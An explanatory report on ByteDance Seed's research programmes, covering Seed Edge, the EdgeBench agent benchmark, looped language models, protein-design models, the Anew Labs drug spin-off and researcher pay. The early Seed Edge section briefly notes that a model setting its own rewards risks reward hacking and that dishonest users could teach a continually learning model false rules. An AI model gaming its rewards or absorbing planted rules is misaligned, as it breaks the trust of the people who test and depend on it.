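ByteDance doesn't define "human-like", but the research topics suggest it means learning from few examples, retaining what was learned and learning by trial and error. The term doesn't refer to feelings or a human personality. A person can learn to use a new coffee machine from one demonstration, remember how a year later and find out what an unlabelled button does by trying it. A language model usually learns from trillions of tokens before its release, and its parameters then stay fixed while people use it.

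### What the researchers would work on

ByteDance names the goals but not the methods. One goal is to find *intrinsic rewards*, which a model generates for itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning depends on outside scores, so it isn't useful for tasks that nobody has written a test for.

Suppose an agent gets unfamiliar laboratory software with no manual. It predicts what each button does, presses it and measures how wrong the prediction was. If the error for one button falls from 0.9 to 0.4 after a few presses, the agent gets a reward of 0.5 for what it has learned. Another button displays a random number, so the error stays at 0.9 and the agent gets no reward. An agent rewarded only for the size of its errors might press that button forever.

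Researchers could then give the agent real tasks in the software and compare it with an agent that had spent the same amount of time pressing buttons at random. The test has to come from outside the model, because reward hacking is a particular risk when a model sets its own rewards.

Another goal is long-term memory. A language model can use only the text in its *context*, the limited amount it can take in at once, plus whatever the surrounding software saves and retrieves. If a user mentions in March that her daughter is allergic to sesame, an assistant should remember this when the user plans a birthday dinner in October, and also remember if she wrote in August that the allergy had gone. A good test would plant hundreds of such facts, change some of them, add months of unrelated conversation, and count how often the model uses the latest version.

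A model that learned after deployment would get better at a task as well as remember facts. If a company changed its refund period from 30 days to 14, for example, its customer service agent would have to work out which of its learned responses no longer apply. Developers could update the parameters after each day's conversations, but new training can damage old skills, and dishonest users could teach the model false rules. Developers therefore need to measure both how well the model learns new rules and how well it keeps its other skills. An agent whose score on the new rules rises from 40 to 80 has not learned well if its score on everything else falls from 90 to 60.

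ByteDance also wants to extract knowledge from video, sound and other data with a very low *signal-to-noise ratio*, meaning that little of it is useful. If an hour-long video of a bicycle repair shows the mechanic fitting the chain for 40 seconds, only about 1% of it is important, whereas a written manual has already left out the rest. A model that learns by predicting every pixel may mostly learn to predict shadows and the mechanic's sleeves, and captions often omit the detail that matters. To test whether the videos help, researchers could train one model with them and one without, then ask both about things that the manuals don't explain. ByteDance has an obvious interest in the result, because it is short of good text and has a lot of video on its apps.

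The last goal is for models to use tools and act on what they see, for example by booking a clinic appointment on a website whose buttons have moved. Small errors add up, so an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 67% of the time. The natural measure of success is the share of whole tasks an agent finishes in software it has never used, without doing anything the user didn't want.

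### How Seed Edge differs from product work

Seed's product teams work on some of the same problems. The introduction to *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), for example, describes a model that ByteDance developed for tool use and tasks with many steps. The main differences are how long researchers have to work on a question and who chooses it.

On the page for its *Seed Edge* programme, ByteDance Seed promises small groups, computing resources for each project, and no half-yearly reviews. Members are also exempt from OKRs ("objectives and key results"), the targets that many technology companies use to judge staff. In March 2025, ByteDance Seed used an earlier version of the page to encourage members to propose questions and form their own teams, and said the programme would manage its computing resources independently. TechNode contrasted this approach with ByteDance's earlier strategy of developing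 models quickly with fewer resources.

These terms suit research that may produce nothing for two years. A researcher reviewed every six months has good reason to choose a small, safe improvement to the next Doubao model instead. Researchers are free to propose projects but may not be able to carry them out. At the launch, ByteDance promised computing resources for "all selected subjects", which implies that proposals go through a selection process. ByteDance has not published how much computing power Seed Edge gets or how many proposals it turns down.

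ByteDance advertised for experienced Seed Edge researchers in Seattle in April 2025 and in San Jose that September. The two listings have the same research topics and requirements. Applicants need research experience but only a bachelor's degree, and ByteDance encourages them to prepare a presentation of their research and bring their own ideas. Neither listing includes the promise of separate computing resources. The Seattle job may have closed before Bloomberg's count, since both Seed Edge listings in the later sample of 33 are in San Jose.

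The topics in the American listings also differ from those in Seed's own accounts:

| Topic | Launch, January 2025 | US listings | Seed's page, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards a model generates for itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long-term memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learning after deployment | No | Implied | Yes |
| Knowledge from images, video and sound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tools and agents | No | Yes | Yes |
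| Models designed around new hardware | Yes | No | Yes |
| Replacements for next-token prediction | Yes | No | No |

The launch was the most radical of the three. ByteDance wanted alternatives to next-token prediction, large-scale pretraining and even *backpropagation*, the standard way to work out how each parameter should change. It had settled on narrower problems by the time it wrote the American listings. ByteDance gives no reason for leaving hardware out, and a researcher could still propose it.

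### EdgeBench

Seed Edge's best-documented result is *EdgeBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents learn on the job. The byline is only "ByteDance Seed", but Seed lists the work on the programme's page, and 雷峰网's *Seed STEM科学家计划启动，邀请100位学者探索AI加速科学发现* (2026) also credits the Edge team, so the attribution is firm. It isn't clear whether anyone in America took part.

EdgeBench has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games. More than 90% of them are new, according to ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a shorter account of the research. An agent has at least 12 hours for each task. Human experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on the tasks for which Seed recorded their time. The agent works in a closed workspace where it can run its own tests. It submits its work to a separate judge, which applies hidden tests and sends back scores or comments.

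Seed's researchers ran five models, none of them ByteDance's own, three times on every task. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, averaging 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came last, rising from 23.3 to 31.0. Most of the improvement came early. Opus gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours but only 0.4 in the final two.

The researchers found that the average scores closely followed this curve:

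S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢd / t)^β)

S is the best score so far and t is the time spent. Sₘₐₓ is the ceiling, tₘᵢd is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β controls how steep the rise is. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of two hours and a β of 0.5, an agent would score 30 after two hours, 40 after eight and 48 after 32, with each fourfold increase in time adding fewer points than the one before.

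Seed's researchers explain the curve by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes its neighbours easier to reach. If x is the share already achieved, the rate of progress is βx(1 − x). Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. The researchers measure this rate against the logarithm of time because they assume each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching.

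The average R² is 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit, but this is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because a best score so far can never fall and averaging hundreds of runs smooths out the jumps in each one. Three other S-shaped curves also fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39. The forecasts are more impressive. The researchers used only the first 6.5 hours to predict the rest of each model's average curve, with a typical error of less than one point.

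To test whether scores rise only because an agent with more time gets more lucky guesses, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 17 tasks, with either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour runs, of which only the best counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate runs 36.1. Experience evidently helped, though some of the 6.9-point difference may come from the time each new run lost reading the task and setting up again.

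Memory also affected performance. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 with a context of 1 million tokens scored 5.8 points higher after two hours than the same model with 200,000 tokens, and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Both versions could keep notes in files, but the notes did not fully make up for the smaller context.

In one example of this learning, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational waves from the raw detector data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. After four hours, the judge's feedback showed that the weakest part was the motion of the objects that had produced the waves. The agent concentrated on estimating their masses, and within an hour its score for that part rose from 64.2 to 89.0. Its overall score went from 42.8 to 67.0 by the end of the run.

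This still falls short of the learning described in the job advertisements. The agents kept what they learned in their context and files, and their parameters did not change. EdgeBench measures improvement within a single task, whereas a physicist who spent 12 hours on gravitational waves would probably be better at the next physics problem. Seed also left out tasks that depend mainly on vision, so the test has little bearing on the goals for video or for using software by sight.

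The researchers also estimated that the speed at which leading agents learn doubles about every three months. They measured speed as the points gained in two hours on 18 tasks where the models had similar first scores. This speed rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The estimate is based on a small set of tasks and less than a year of releases. The GPT models also ran in different agent software from the others, so the comparison isn't purely between models.

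### A model that reuses its layers

The other result on Seed Edge's page is LoopLM, a language model that runs through the same layers several times before producing each token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two such models, called Ouro. The first author is Rui-Jie Zhu, not Seed's Zhu Wenjia. The authors come from Seed and ten other institutions, including Princeton and the University of California, Santa Cruz. The page is good evidence that Seed Edge was involved, but it doesn't show which authors belonged to the programme.

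The smaller Ouro model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers. It can run those layers up to four times, for 96 layers of calculation. After each loop, a small added component called the exit gate estimates whether to stop. For example, it might give a 20% chance of stopping after the first loop and, if the model continues, a 50% chance after the second. The total chance of having stopped by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the developer has set the threshold at 50%, the model stops there and skips the last two loops. The model can therefore do less calculation for easy tokens than for hard ones.

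After training on 7.7 trillion tokens, the smaller Ouro scored 82.4 on a set of math problems, compared with 59.6 for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. On a broad knowledge test, Ouro scored 67.4 and Qwen3 73.2. This pattern fits the researchers' controlled experiments, in which looping made a model better at combining facts but did not help it store more of them. Looping saves mostly memory, since four loops through 1.4 billion parameters take roughly as much calculation as one pass through 5.6 billion.

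Training with eight loops was unstable, so the researchers reduced the number to four. They also tried reinforcement learning in two ways, but neither improved the finished model. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) later described the benefits of extra loops as unreliable, especially in Ouro.

Ouro is an early example of reasoning inside a model's calculations, which Zhu Wenjia expects to become more common. It has less to do with human-like learning, because it changes how a model thinks about a question without affecting whether the model learns from the answer.

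### The Seed STEM Fellows Program

On 23 July 2026, the Edge team announced that it would invite 100 scientists to work with Seed for about six months, according to IT之家's *字节跳动启动Seed STEM科学家计划，邀请100位学者推动AI加速科学发现* (2026). The programme is separate from the nearly 100 American openings that Bloomberg reported. It began five months later, the places are temporary, and the work is in Beijing's Haidian District. ByteDance Seed says it is gradually opening other locations but does not name them, so an American one is possible.

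Established academics and senior experts from industry can join as scientific advisers, and doctoral students as interns. Applicants had to have or be studying for a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or have equivalent research experience. They also had to use AI heavily in their work and, by 30 September, describe one or two important problems in their field that they wanted to tackle. Seed offers pay, computing resources and help from its AI researchers.

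EdgeBench suggests why Seed wants scientists on site. Its 39 science and machine-learning tasks use data and experimental settings from working scientists, who know which problems are worth solving and can tell a real result from a plausible mistake. An AI researcher without their training would struggle to write such a task, let alone judge a new answer to it.

ByteDance does not appear to have announced how many scientists joined. If the first group started soon after the deadline, its six months will run into spring 2027.

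## The drug-discovery jobs

Seed's science jobs are for people who build models of proteins and drug-like molecules. The San Jose listing is for a researcher who would predict protein structures, analyse the shapes molecules take and design new proteins. The researcher would also reproduce other groups' methods, test them on public data and work with a "multidisciplinary drug discovery team".

In June 2026, four months after Bloomberg's report, ByteDance began turning its drug-discovery unit into a separate company, Anew Labs. It also moved its protein-structure researchers into that unit, according to Cheng's *ByteDance spins out drug discovery unit to test AI4S commercialization*. Anyone who took one of the science jobs may therefore have a different employer now.

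### Machine-learning researchers and biologists

Only some of the science jobs fit Bloomberg's description of them as being for people with backgrounds in biology, physics and chemistry. In the San Jose listing, those three sciences are the subjects of the models, but applicants need to be working on a doctorate in computer science, computer engineering or a similar field. ByteDance used nearly the same text in a listing for graduates starting in 2026. For another job with a 2026 start, *Research Scientist Graduate, Biomolecular Structure Foundation Models, (Seed AI-for-Science)*, a doctorate in machine learning is enough if the applicant is curious about unfamiliar sciences.

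The Seattle job, *Research Scientist, Computational Biology (Seed AI-for-Science)*, requires a doctorate in a field such as structural biology or biophysics, one to five years of further experience, and practice in combining laboratory measurements with computer models. The surviving copy of the listing has no date and the job is not in the sample of 33, so it may not have been open in February. But both this listing and the graduate listing for structure models contain the phrase "open, high-precision, generalizable models" that Bloomberg quoted, so Bloomberg's reporters were probably reading one of them or a similar listing.

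The two kinds of researcher tend to catch different mistakes. A machine-learning researcher may notice that a model scores well only because its test data resemble its training data. A structural biologist is more likely to notice that the model has placed a charged part of a drug in an oily pocket, where it would rarely stay.

Some of the work has little to do with medicine. ByteDance Seed's *AI for Science* page also covers quantum chemistry and simulations of how molecules move, and includes a 2025 paper on chemical reactions at surfaces, which matter for catalysts and clean energy.

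### From a sequence to a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in that shape, so it helps to know where every atom is. Laboratories can determine this with X-rays or electron microscopes, but the work can take months and fails for some proteins.

Seed's main structure predictor, Protenix, is an open reproduction of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) describes the AlphaFold 3 steps below. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a drug with 30 non-hydrogen atoms fits a protein with 300 amino acids.

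1. **The input.** The program makes one token for each amino acid and one for each of the drug's 30 atoms, 330 in all. It also lines up the protein's sequence with those of related proteins, often from other species. If positions 40 and 210 tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein.
2. **The relations between the parts.** A network keeps a list of numbers for each token and another for each pair of tokens, which makes 330 × 330 = 108,900 pairs. It refines these lists in 48 blocks of calculation. Distances have to be consistent: if A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.)
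3. **The atom positions.** A diffusion model starts with random positions for all the atoms and removes the noise, much as Seedance does with video, using the lists from step 2 as a guide.
4. **The confidence score.** Another part of the network estimates how accurate the result is. By default, AlphaFold 3 makes five candidate structures for each random starting number and puts the one with the highest score first.

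For a structure with no floppy stretches and no overlapping atoms, AlphaFold 3's score is 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM. ipTM is an estimate of how well the model placed the protein and the drug relative to each other, and pTM is an estimate of how well it predicted the structure as a whole. Both run from 0 to 1. A candidate with an ipTM of 0.90 and a pTM of 0.80 scores 0.88, while one with an ipTM of 0.70 and a pTM of 0.95 scores 0.75, because placement counts for more.

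The model can be confident and wrong. If each candidate has a 30% chance of being right, five independent candidates include at least one right answer about 83% of the time, but this helps only if the score identifies it. The choice can also depend on the hardware. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* explains that the same random numbers pass through differently compiled code on different chips, so the results can differ.

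The San Jose job also covers the shapes of flexible molecules. A drug with five rotatable bonds, each preferring three angles, has up to 3⁵ = 243 basic shapes, and perhaps one of them fits the pocket. Proteins move too, so a single predicted structure can miss a pocket that opens only briefly. Anew Labs has a model of this movement, AnewSampling, but its developers consider the shortage of good data on moving molecules their biggest bottleneck, according to Huxiu's *临床资产为零，估值15亿美元* (2026).

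### How to tell whether a prediction is right

Researchers commonly count a drug's predicted position as correct if it is within 2 Å of the real one. They line up the predicted protein with the real protein, measure how far each of the drug's n atoms is from its true place, and calculate the root-mean-square deviation:

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

If the four atoms of a tiny molecule are off by 1, 1, 2 and 3 Å, the squared errors add up to 15, their average is 3.75, and the square root of that, the RMSD, is about 1.94 Å. The prediction passes even though one atom is 3 Å out of place, which can be enough to miss an important contact with the protein. If that atom were 3.5 Å off, the RMSD would be 2.14 Å and the prediction would fail. Either way, the result doesn't show how strongly the drug binds.

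*PoseX* (2025) tested Protenix alongside other AI models and older programs that use approximate physical forces to fit a drug into a protein. The task was cross-docking, in which the protein's structure was determined in an experiment with a different drug, or with none. The AI models beat the physics-based programs overall. The researchers used Protenix version 0.4.2, so the comparison is a poor guide to later versions.

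That version's training data ended in October 2021, a cut-off meant to exclude later structures. The cut-off isn't enough by itself, because a structure from 2023 may be almost identical to one from 2019. A model that placed 85% of 400 familiar drugs correctly but only 30% of 100 unfamiliar ones would still average 74%, so a good average can hide poor results on unfamiliar drugs.

Models of this kind tend to be weaker on molecules and pockets unlike those in their training data. This is a serious problem for a drug company, because the most valuable new drugs often involve chemistry that nobody has published. A fair test therefore groups cases by how closely they resemble the training data and scores each group separately.

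### Protenix and Seed's other predictors

Protenix began outside Seed. *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and Gu, 2025) cites the model's first report under the name of a science team in ByteDance's Applied Machine Learning group. ByteDance released the model in January 2025 and Protenix-v1 in February 2026, the month of Bloomberg's report, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026).

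Protenix-v1 has 368 million parameters, far fewer than Seed's language models. ByteDance reported that it was the first open-source model to outperform AlphaFold 3 across a varied set of tests when both had the same cut-off date for training data, similar numbers of parameters and the same amount of computing for each prediction. These conditions make the result much more convincing, because a model with newer training data may have been trained on some of the answers, and one that makes 100 candidates has many more chances to produce a good one than one that makes five.

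ByteDance released Protenix-v1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, so companies as well as universities can use and modify it. DeepMind, by contrast, released AlphaFold 3's trained parameters only for non-commercial use. ByteDance has since released Protenix-v2, also as open source. A smaller Protenix model, *Protenix-Mini* (2025), needs less computing because it has a more compact network and takes fewer diffusion steps.

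A related model, AlphaRank, predicts how strongly a drug binds. ByteDance's researchers took the part of Protenix that learns the relations between tokens and trained it further on measurements of real drugs and proteins. In a 2025 workshop paper, they compared AlphaRank with free-energy calculations, a slower method based on physical simulation. By March 2026, they had released neither AlphaRank's code nor a fuller paper, so outsiders could not check it as they can Protenix.

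SeedFold is a second structure predictor from a different team, though Chan Lu, one of its two project leads, had also worked on the first Protenix. Huxiu reported that several ByteDance groups were training such models separately. This resembles the duplication that Wu Yonghui found elsewhere in Seed. SeedFold's technical lead, Gu Quanquan, left ByteDance the month the groups' merger became public.

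The SeedFold paper gives its lead authors' affiliation as "ByteDance Seed", with no city, so it doesn't show whether they worked in San Jose, Seattle or China. Protenix also has open American competition. In May 2026, Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, released ESMFold2 as part of a set of tools for predicting and designing proteins.

### Designing proteins that bind

A structure predictor shows how a known molecule might fit a target. Protein design looks for a new protein, called a binder, that will stick to the target. For example, a researcher might want a binder that blocks PD-L1, a protein that some tumours use to protect themselves from the immune system.

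*PXDesign*, from Seed's Protenix team, offers two ways to do this. In one, a diffusion model generates candidate binders for the target. In the other, which researchers call hallucination, the program starts with a random protein and keeps changing it until a structure predictor predicts with high confidence that it will bind. Protenix and another predictor then check the candidates, and the laboratory makes only the most promising ones.

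Checking the designs can matter as much as producing them. If 50 out of 1,000 candidates would bind, a laboratory that picked candidates to test at random would have a 5% success rate. A filter that keeps 40 candidates, 16 of which would bind, raises the rate to 40%, although it also discards 34 good designs.

Scientists measure binding strength by the *dissociation constant*, or K<sub>D</sub>, which is the concentration of free binder at which half of the target is occupied. A lower K<sub>D</sub> means stronger binding. At a free binder concentration C, the share of the target that is occupied is C / (C + K<sub>D</sub>), so at 100 nanomolar, a K<sub>D</sub> of 1 nanomolar gives 99% and a K<sub>D</sub> of 1,000 nanomolar gives 9%.

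In the first set of results, PXDesign had hit rates of 20–73% on five of six targets, including PD-L1 and part of the coronavirus's spike protein. Its success rates were two to six times those of strong earlier methods such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo. Seed's team calls these hits "nanomolar", but its *PXDesign* project page uses that label for anything below 1,000 nanomolar. That threshold is reasonable for a first experiment but far too weak for most medicines of this kind. The sixth target, the inflammatory protein TNF-α, "remains challenging". The hit rates in *PXDesign*'s revised abstract are 17–82% on six of seven targets.

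Gu's group in Seed developed a second design model, SeedProteo. *SeedProteo* (2025) reports hit rates of 70–80%, with some binders at picomolar strength, a thousand times stronger than nanomolar. The paper also reports the best computer-test results among open-source methods. The laboratory tests covered only two targets, so they don't show how well the model would work on a harder one such as TNF-α. Outside researchers can use the model through a website.

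Anew Labs published a model with a wider range, AnewOmni, in March 2026. It was trained on more than 5 million molecular complexes and designs small molecules, short protein chains and miniature antibodies. Its success rates were between 23% and 75% in small laboratory tests on KRAS G12D, a protein in some cancers, and PCSK9, which affects cholesterol, according to The Next Web's *The company that built TikTok’s algorithm is now designing drugs*. The largest American experiment of this type was much bigger, with NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* project and several partners screening over a million candidate binders for 133 targets.

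| Model | Developer | Targets | Reported hit rate |
|---|---|---:|---|
| PXDesign, first results | ByteDance Seed | 6 | 20–73% on five |
| PXDesign, revised results | ByteDance Seed | 7 | 17–82% on six |
| SeedProteo | ByteDance Seed | 2 | 70–80% |
| AnewOmni | Anew Labs | 2 | 23–75% |
| Proteina-Complexa | NVIDIA | 133 | Up to 63.5% |

These figures can't be used to rank the models. The teams chose different targets and tested different numbers of designs, and an easy target can raise a hit rate more than a better model does. Small tests are also imprecise. If seven out of ten designs bind, the true rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 93%.

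### From a binding molecule to a medicine

Finding a molecule that binds its target in a laboratory dish is an early step towards a drug. Chemists then change the molecule many times to make it stronger and safer, a process called lead optimisation. Improving one property often worsens another. Adding an oily group, for example, might make a molecule bind ten times as strongly but stop it dissolving in the gut, so it no longer works as a pill.

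The developer then tests the best version for safety, including in animals, and asks a regulator for permission to try it in people. Phase I trials mainly test safety, phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase III trials test it in many more patients. The industry's rule of thumb is that developing a drug takes ten years and a billion dollars, according to 吕 (2026), in *字节拆出一家AI制药公司，首轮融资2.9亿美元，估值15亿美元*.

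AI speeds up the early steps of drug development more than the later ones. Huxiu reports that by mid-2026, about 180 drug programmes had originated with AI, and the US Food and Drug Administration had approved none of the drugs. AI-discovered molecules had passed phase I trials more often than conventional ones, but did about as well from phase II onwards. A better molecule does not help much if blocking its target has little effect on the disease.

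### ByteDance's drug candidate

Anew Labs has four drug programmes, none of which has reached human trials. The most advanced is AN-5162, a small molecule against IL-17, a family of signalling proteins that drive inflammation in diseases such as psoriasis. Chris Li, the company's head of biology, presented the molecule at an immunology conference in Boston in April 2026. Another targets IL-4R, a receptor involved in allergic inflammation. Anew has not disclosed the targets of the other two.

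The IL-17A and IL-17F protein chains work in pairs, and AN-5162 is meant to block all three combinations: AA, AF and FF. The FF pair is the hardest to block because it lacks the kind of pocket that a small molecule normally fits into. Eli Lilly, Novartis and other large companies have been working on small molecules that block only IL-17A, according to Huxiu.

IL-17 is a sensible choice for a company with no record in medicine. Patients already take injected antibodies that block it, such as Novartis's secukinumab, so there is little doubt that blocking it can work. It is not yet clear whether a pill can block it safely and strongly enough. A successful pill would be more convenient than injections and cheaper to make.

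Seed's results with protein binders are weak evidence that this pill will succeed. PXDesign and SeedProteo design proteins, which are usually injected because the gut normally digests them. AnewOmni's tests are more relevant because it can design small molecules, but those tests were for other targets.

ByteDance's drug researchers probably worked on IL-17 for some time before the Boston meeting. In March 2025, researchers from Anew Therapeutics Pte Ltd. described oral IL-17A inhibitors for psoriasis, according to BioWorld's *Discovery of potent and orally bioavailable IL-17A inhibitors* (2025). The name and the target suggest, but don't prove, that the company was ByteDance's unit.

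At least one competitor is ahead. Ascletis Pharma, a Hong Kong company that also used AI, has tested its oral IL-17 inhibitor, ASC50, in a US phase I trial with healthy people and psoriasis patients. The company reported no serious adverse events, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

AN-5162's timetable is unclear. Huxiu reported in September that Anew planned to apply in the last quarter of 2026 for permission to start human trials. The Economic Observer's *AI制药的陌生来客* (2026), published a month later, described the molecule as still in lead optimisation. Formal safety studies normally come after that stage and take months, so either the description was out of date or the plan was optimistic. Anew does not appear to have announced an application by early December.

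The odds of approval remain poor even if the trials begin on time. The Next Web puts the industry's failure rate in human trials at 90%. If all four of Anew's drugs reached trials and each had an independent 10% chance of success, the company would have about a 34% chance of getting at least one approved.

### Anew Labs as a company

ByteDance started the drug unit in 2021 under Liu Kai, a former healthcare investor. The unit had about 50 core staff when it separated from ByteDance, which transferred the team, its algorithms and its drug programmes to the new company, Anew. Volcano Engine still supplies the computing power. Anew has its headquarters in Shanghai and offices in Singapore and the United States. The Economic Observer and The Next Web place the American office in San Jose, while 吕 places it in San Francisco.

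Seed also advertised most of its science jobs in San Jose, so the "drug discovery team" in the listing was very likely this unit. It is less clear which researchers moved. Cheng reports that a few employees left but doesn't say how many of the structure-prediction researchers were in America. Seed still has its own science team, whose page lists Protenix as its latest advance. American limits on foreign access to genetic data could affect either team's work.

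In September 2026, Anew raised $290 million from outside investors at a valuation of $1.5 billion, and ByteDance kept 56% of the company, according to *ByteDance AI drug discovery unit raises $290M at $1.5B* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the valuation includes the new money, the investors bought about 19% of Anew, not the 44% that Huxiu says ByteDance gave up in return for the $290 million. The remaining 25% or so may belong to staff or other earlier shareholders.

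Sino Biopharmaceutical, a large Chinese drug company, is a strategic investor in Anew. It could help run trials and sell a finished drug. Cao Fenze, an executive at its subsidiary Chia Tai Tianqing, told the Economic Observer that it hoped to use the technology in real drug projects. But investing does not make it a customer, and at the time of the investment, Anew had not licensed a drug to any other company.

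Some people in the industry doubt that ByteDance's strengths carry over to drug development. Zhou Yiming, the founder of a Chinese AI drug company that has used ByteDance's protein models since 2024, thinks its algorithms are as good as the best foreign ones. But Zhou thinks Anew starts level with or behind other drug developers at choosing targets and deciding which projects to stop. Anew has tried to fill that gap with scientific advisers, including a former principal scientist at the American company Amgen and a protein chemistry director at Takeda's research site in California.

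Anew also depends on outside contractors for all its laboratory experiments, which saves the cost of building laboratories. But it needs those contractors to report failed experiments as carefully as successful ones, because failures are valuable training data and public databases contain few of them. A model trained only on successful binders learns little about what makes a similar molecule fail.

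### American AI companies in the life sciences

American AI companies are also divided between developing drugs and selling tools to drug developers. In April 2026, Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-month-old company with fewer than ten people, for about $400 million, and has started its own drug projects. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model trained for 50 kinds of biological work, which Amgen and Moderna use in their research. Nvidia has set up a laboratory with Eli Lilly, and the two plan to invest more than $1 billion in it over five years, according to 吕.

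OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that OpenAI might invest in or subsidise companies that use its technology to discover drugs, according to the Bloomberg report in The Star.

Anew's closest counterpart is Isomorphic Labs, a London company that Google's parent, Alphabet, created out of DeepMind. Both grew out of a large technology company's research on protein structure, and both are developing their own drugs. In May 2026 Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion, about seven times as much as Anew. It also has agreements with drug companies that could bring in up to $3 billion if the projects reach all their milestones, while Anew has not signed any yet.

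## What the jobs pay and what ByteDance spends on AI

ByteDance advertises lower pay for Seed's science jobs than for its jobs in training systems. For a new PhD starting in 2026, the advertised base salary is $136,800 to $259,200 for building models of proteins and other molecules, while the range for building training systems starts at $244,800. The figures are public because California and Washington State require employers to include pay ranges in job ads.

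### Base pay at Seed, OpenAI and Anthropic

American developers advertised similar jobs in 2026. OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026) is for people early in their careers, and its *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026) is for people who select and improve pretraining data. Two more OpenAI listings, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Personal AGI Model Experience*, offer identical pay. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026) is for an engineer who would turn pretrained models into finished ones. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026), on the job site Serendipath, is a copy of an Anthropic advertisement.

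| Employer | Job | Date | Base pay per year |
|---|---|---|---:|
| ByteDance | Pretraining researcher | 6 January 2026 | $208,800–$616,000 |
| ByteDance | Training systems, new PhD | Undated, 2026 start | $244,800–$450,000 |
| ByteDance | Models for science, new PhD | Undated, 2026 start | $136,800–$259,200 |
| OpenAI | Early-career researcher | 20 March 2026 | $295,000 |
| OpenAI | Pretraining data | 30 May 2026 | $445,000–$555,000 |
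| OpenAI | Post-training | Online in June 2026 | $295,000–$555,000 |
| Anthropic | Post-training | 6 March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining, as copied by Serendipath | 13 April 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 |

For pretraining jobs, the bottom of Anthropic's pay range is 68% above the bottom of Seed's, and the top is 38% above. Seed's range is unusually wide, probably because the listing doesn't require a degree or a minimum number of years of experience. The range could cover both a talented beginner and someone who has led the training of a large model.

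Seed's pay looks more competitive for new graduates in training systems. OpenAI's $295,000 for early-career researchers is well inside Seed's range for those jobs, so a strong candidate could get a higher base salary from ByteDance. A new PhD on Seed's science team could not, because the top of that team's range is $35,800 below OpenAI's figure. The science team may pay less because it competes partly with drug companies and universities for staff.

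These comparisons are limited because a pay range doesn't show what most people are paid. Two employers could both advertise $300,000 to $500,000, even if one paid nearly everyone $320,000 and the other $450,000.

### What base pay leaves out

In its listings, ByteDance also mentions a possible bonus and restricted stock units, which are shares promised to employees and delivered over time. Benefits include health insurance, company contributions to a retirement plan and 17 days of personal leave.

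Shares can make a big difference. Suppose a researcher has a base salary of $300,000, a bonus of $45,000 and $600,000 of stock spread over four years. The yearly total is $495,000, or 65% more than base pay. If the shares double in value, it rises to $645,000, and if they halve, it falls to $420,000. (These amounts are invented, as ByteDance does not advertise the size of its stock awards.)

ByteDance's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees can't sell them at a public price. A private share sale in 2025 valued the company at about $480 billion, according to *Meta and ByteDance Escalate AI Talent War in Silicon Valley* (Zhang Xinyue, 2025). By September 2026, CapLight, a firm that tracks such sales, estimated ByteDance's value at $630 billion, according to *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元* (董). A stock award made at the time of the 2025 sale would have gained almost a third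 on paper.

In 2025, Seed also introduced stock options for people working on foundation models. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and employees earn these options monthly over 18 months. Someone with 1,800 options who left after six months would keep 600. It isn't clear whether Seed's American staff are eligible.

### Competition for researchers

Meta has reportedly offered a few key researchers as much as $300 million over four years. Zhang Xinyue describes ByteDance as one of Meta's main recruiting targets. Qiao Siyuan, for example, left Google DeepMind for Seed in early 2025, around the time Wu Yonghui did, and moved to Meta within months. At least seven people left Seed that year, some for personal reasons.

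Few of these moves clearly involve Seed's American teams. One researcher's *CV* is better evidence of how people join them. The researcher interned at Tencent's AI laboratory in Seattle in 2020, then with ByteDance, remotely in 2022 and in San Jose in 2023. After finishing a doctorate at the University of Illinois, the researcher took a permanent job with ByteDance's science team in Seattle in June 2024.

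Gu Quanquan, one of the researcher's two supervisors in San Jose, later led the technical work on SeedFold and left ByteDance in June 2026. Gu was probably working in America while supervising an intern there, so this was likely a departure from Seed's American staff.

Chinese companies also recruit from one another. In March 2026, Tencent hired several senior Seed engineers who had worked on training systems, reinforcement learning and visual AI, according to TechNode's *Tencent hires multiple core engineers from ByteDance's Seed AI team* (2026). TechNode did not report where the engineers were based.

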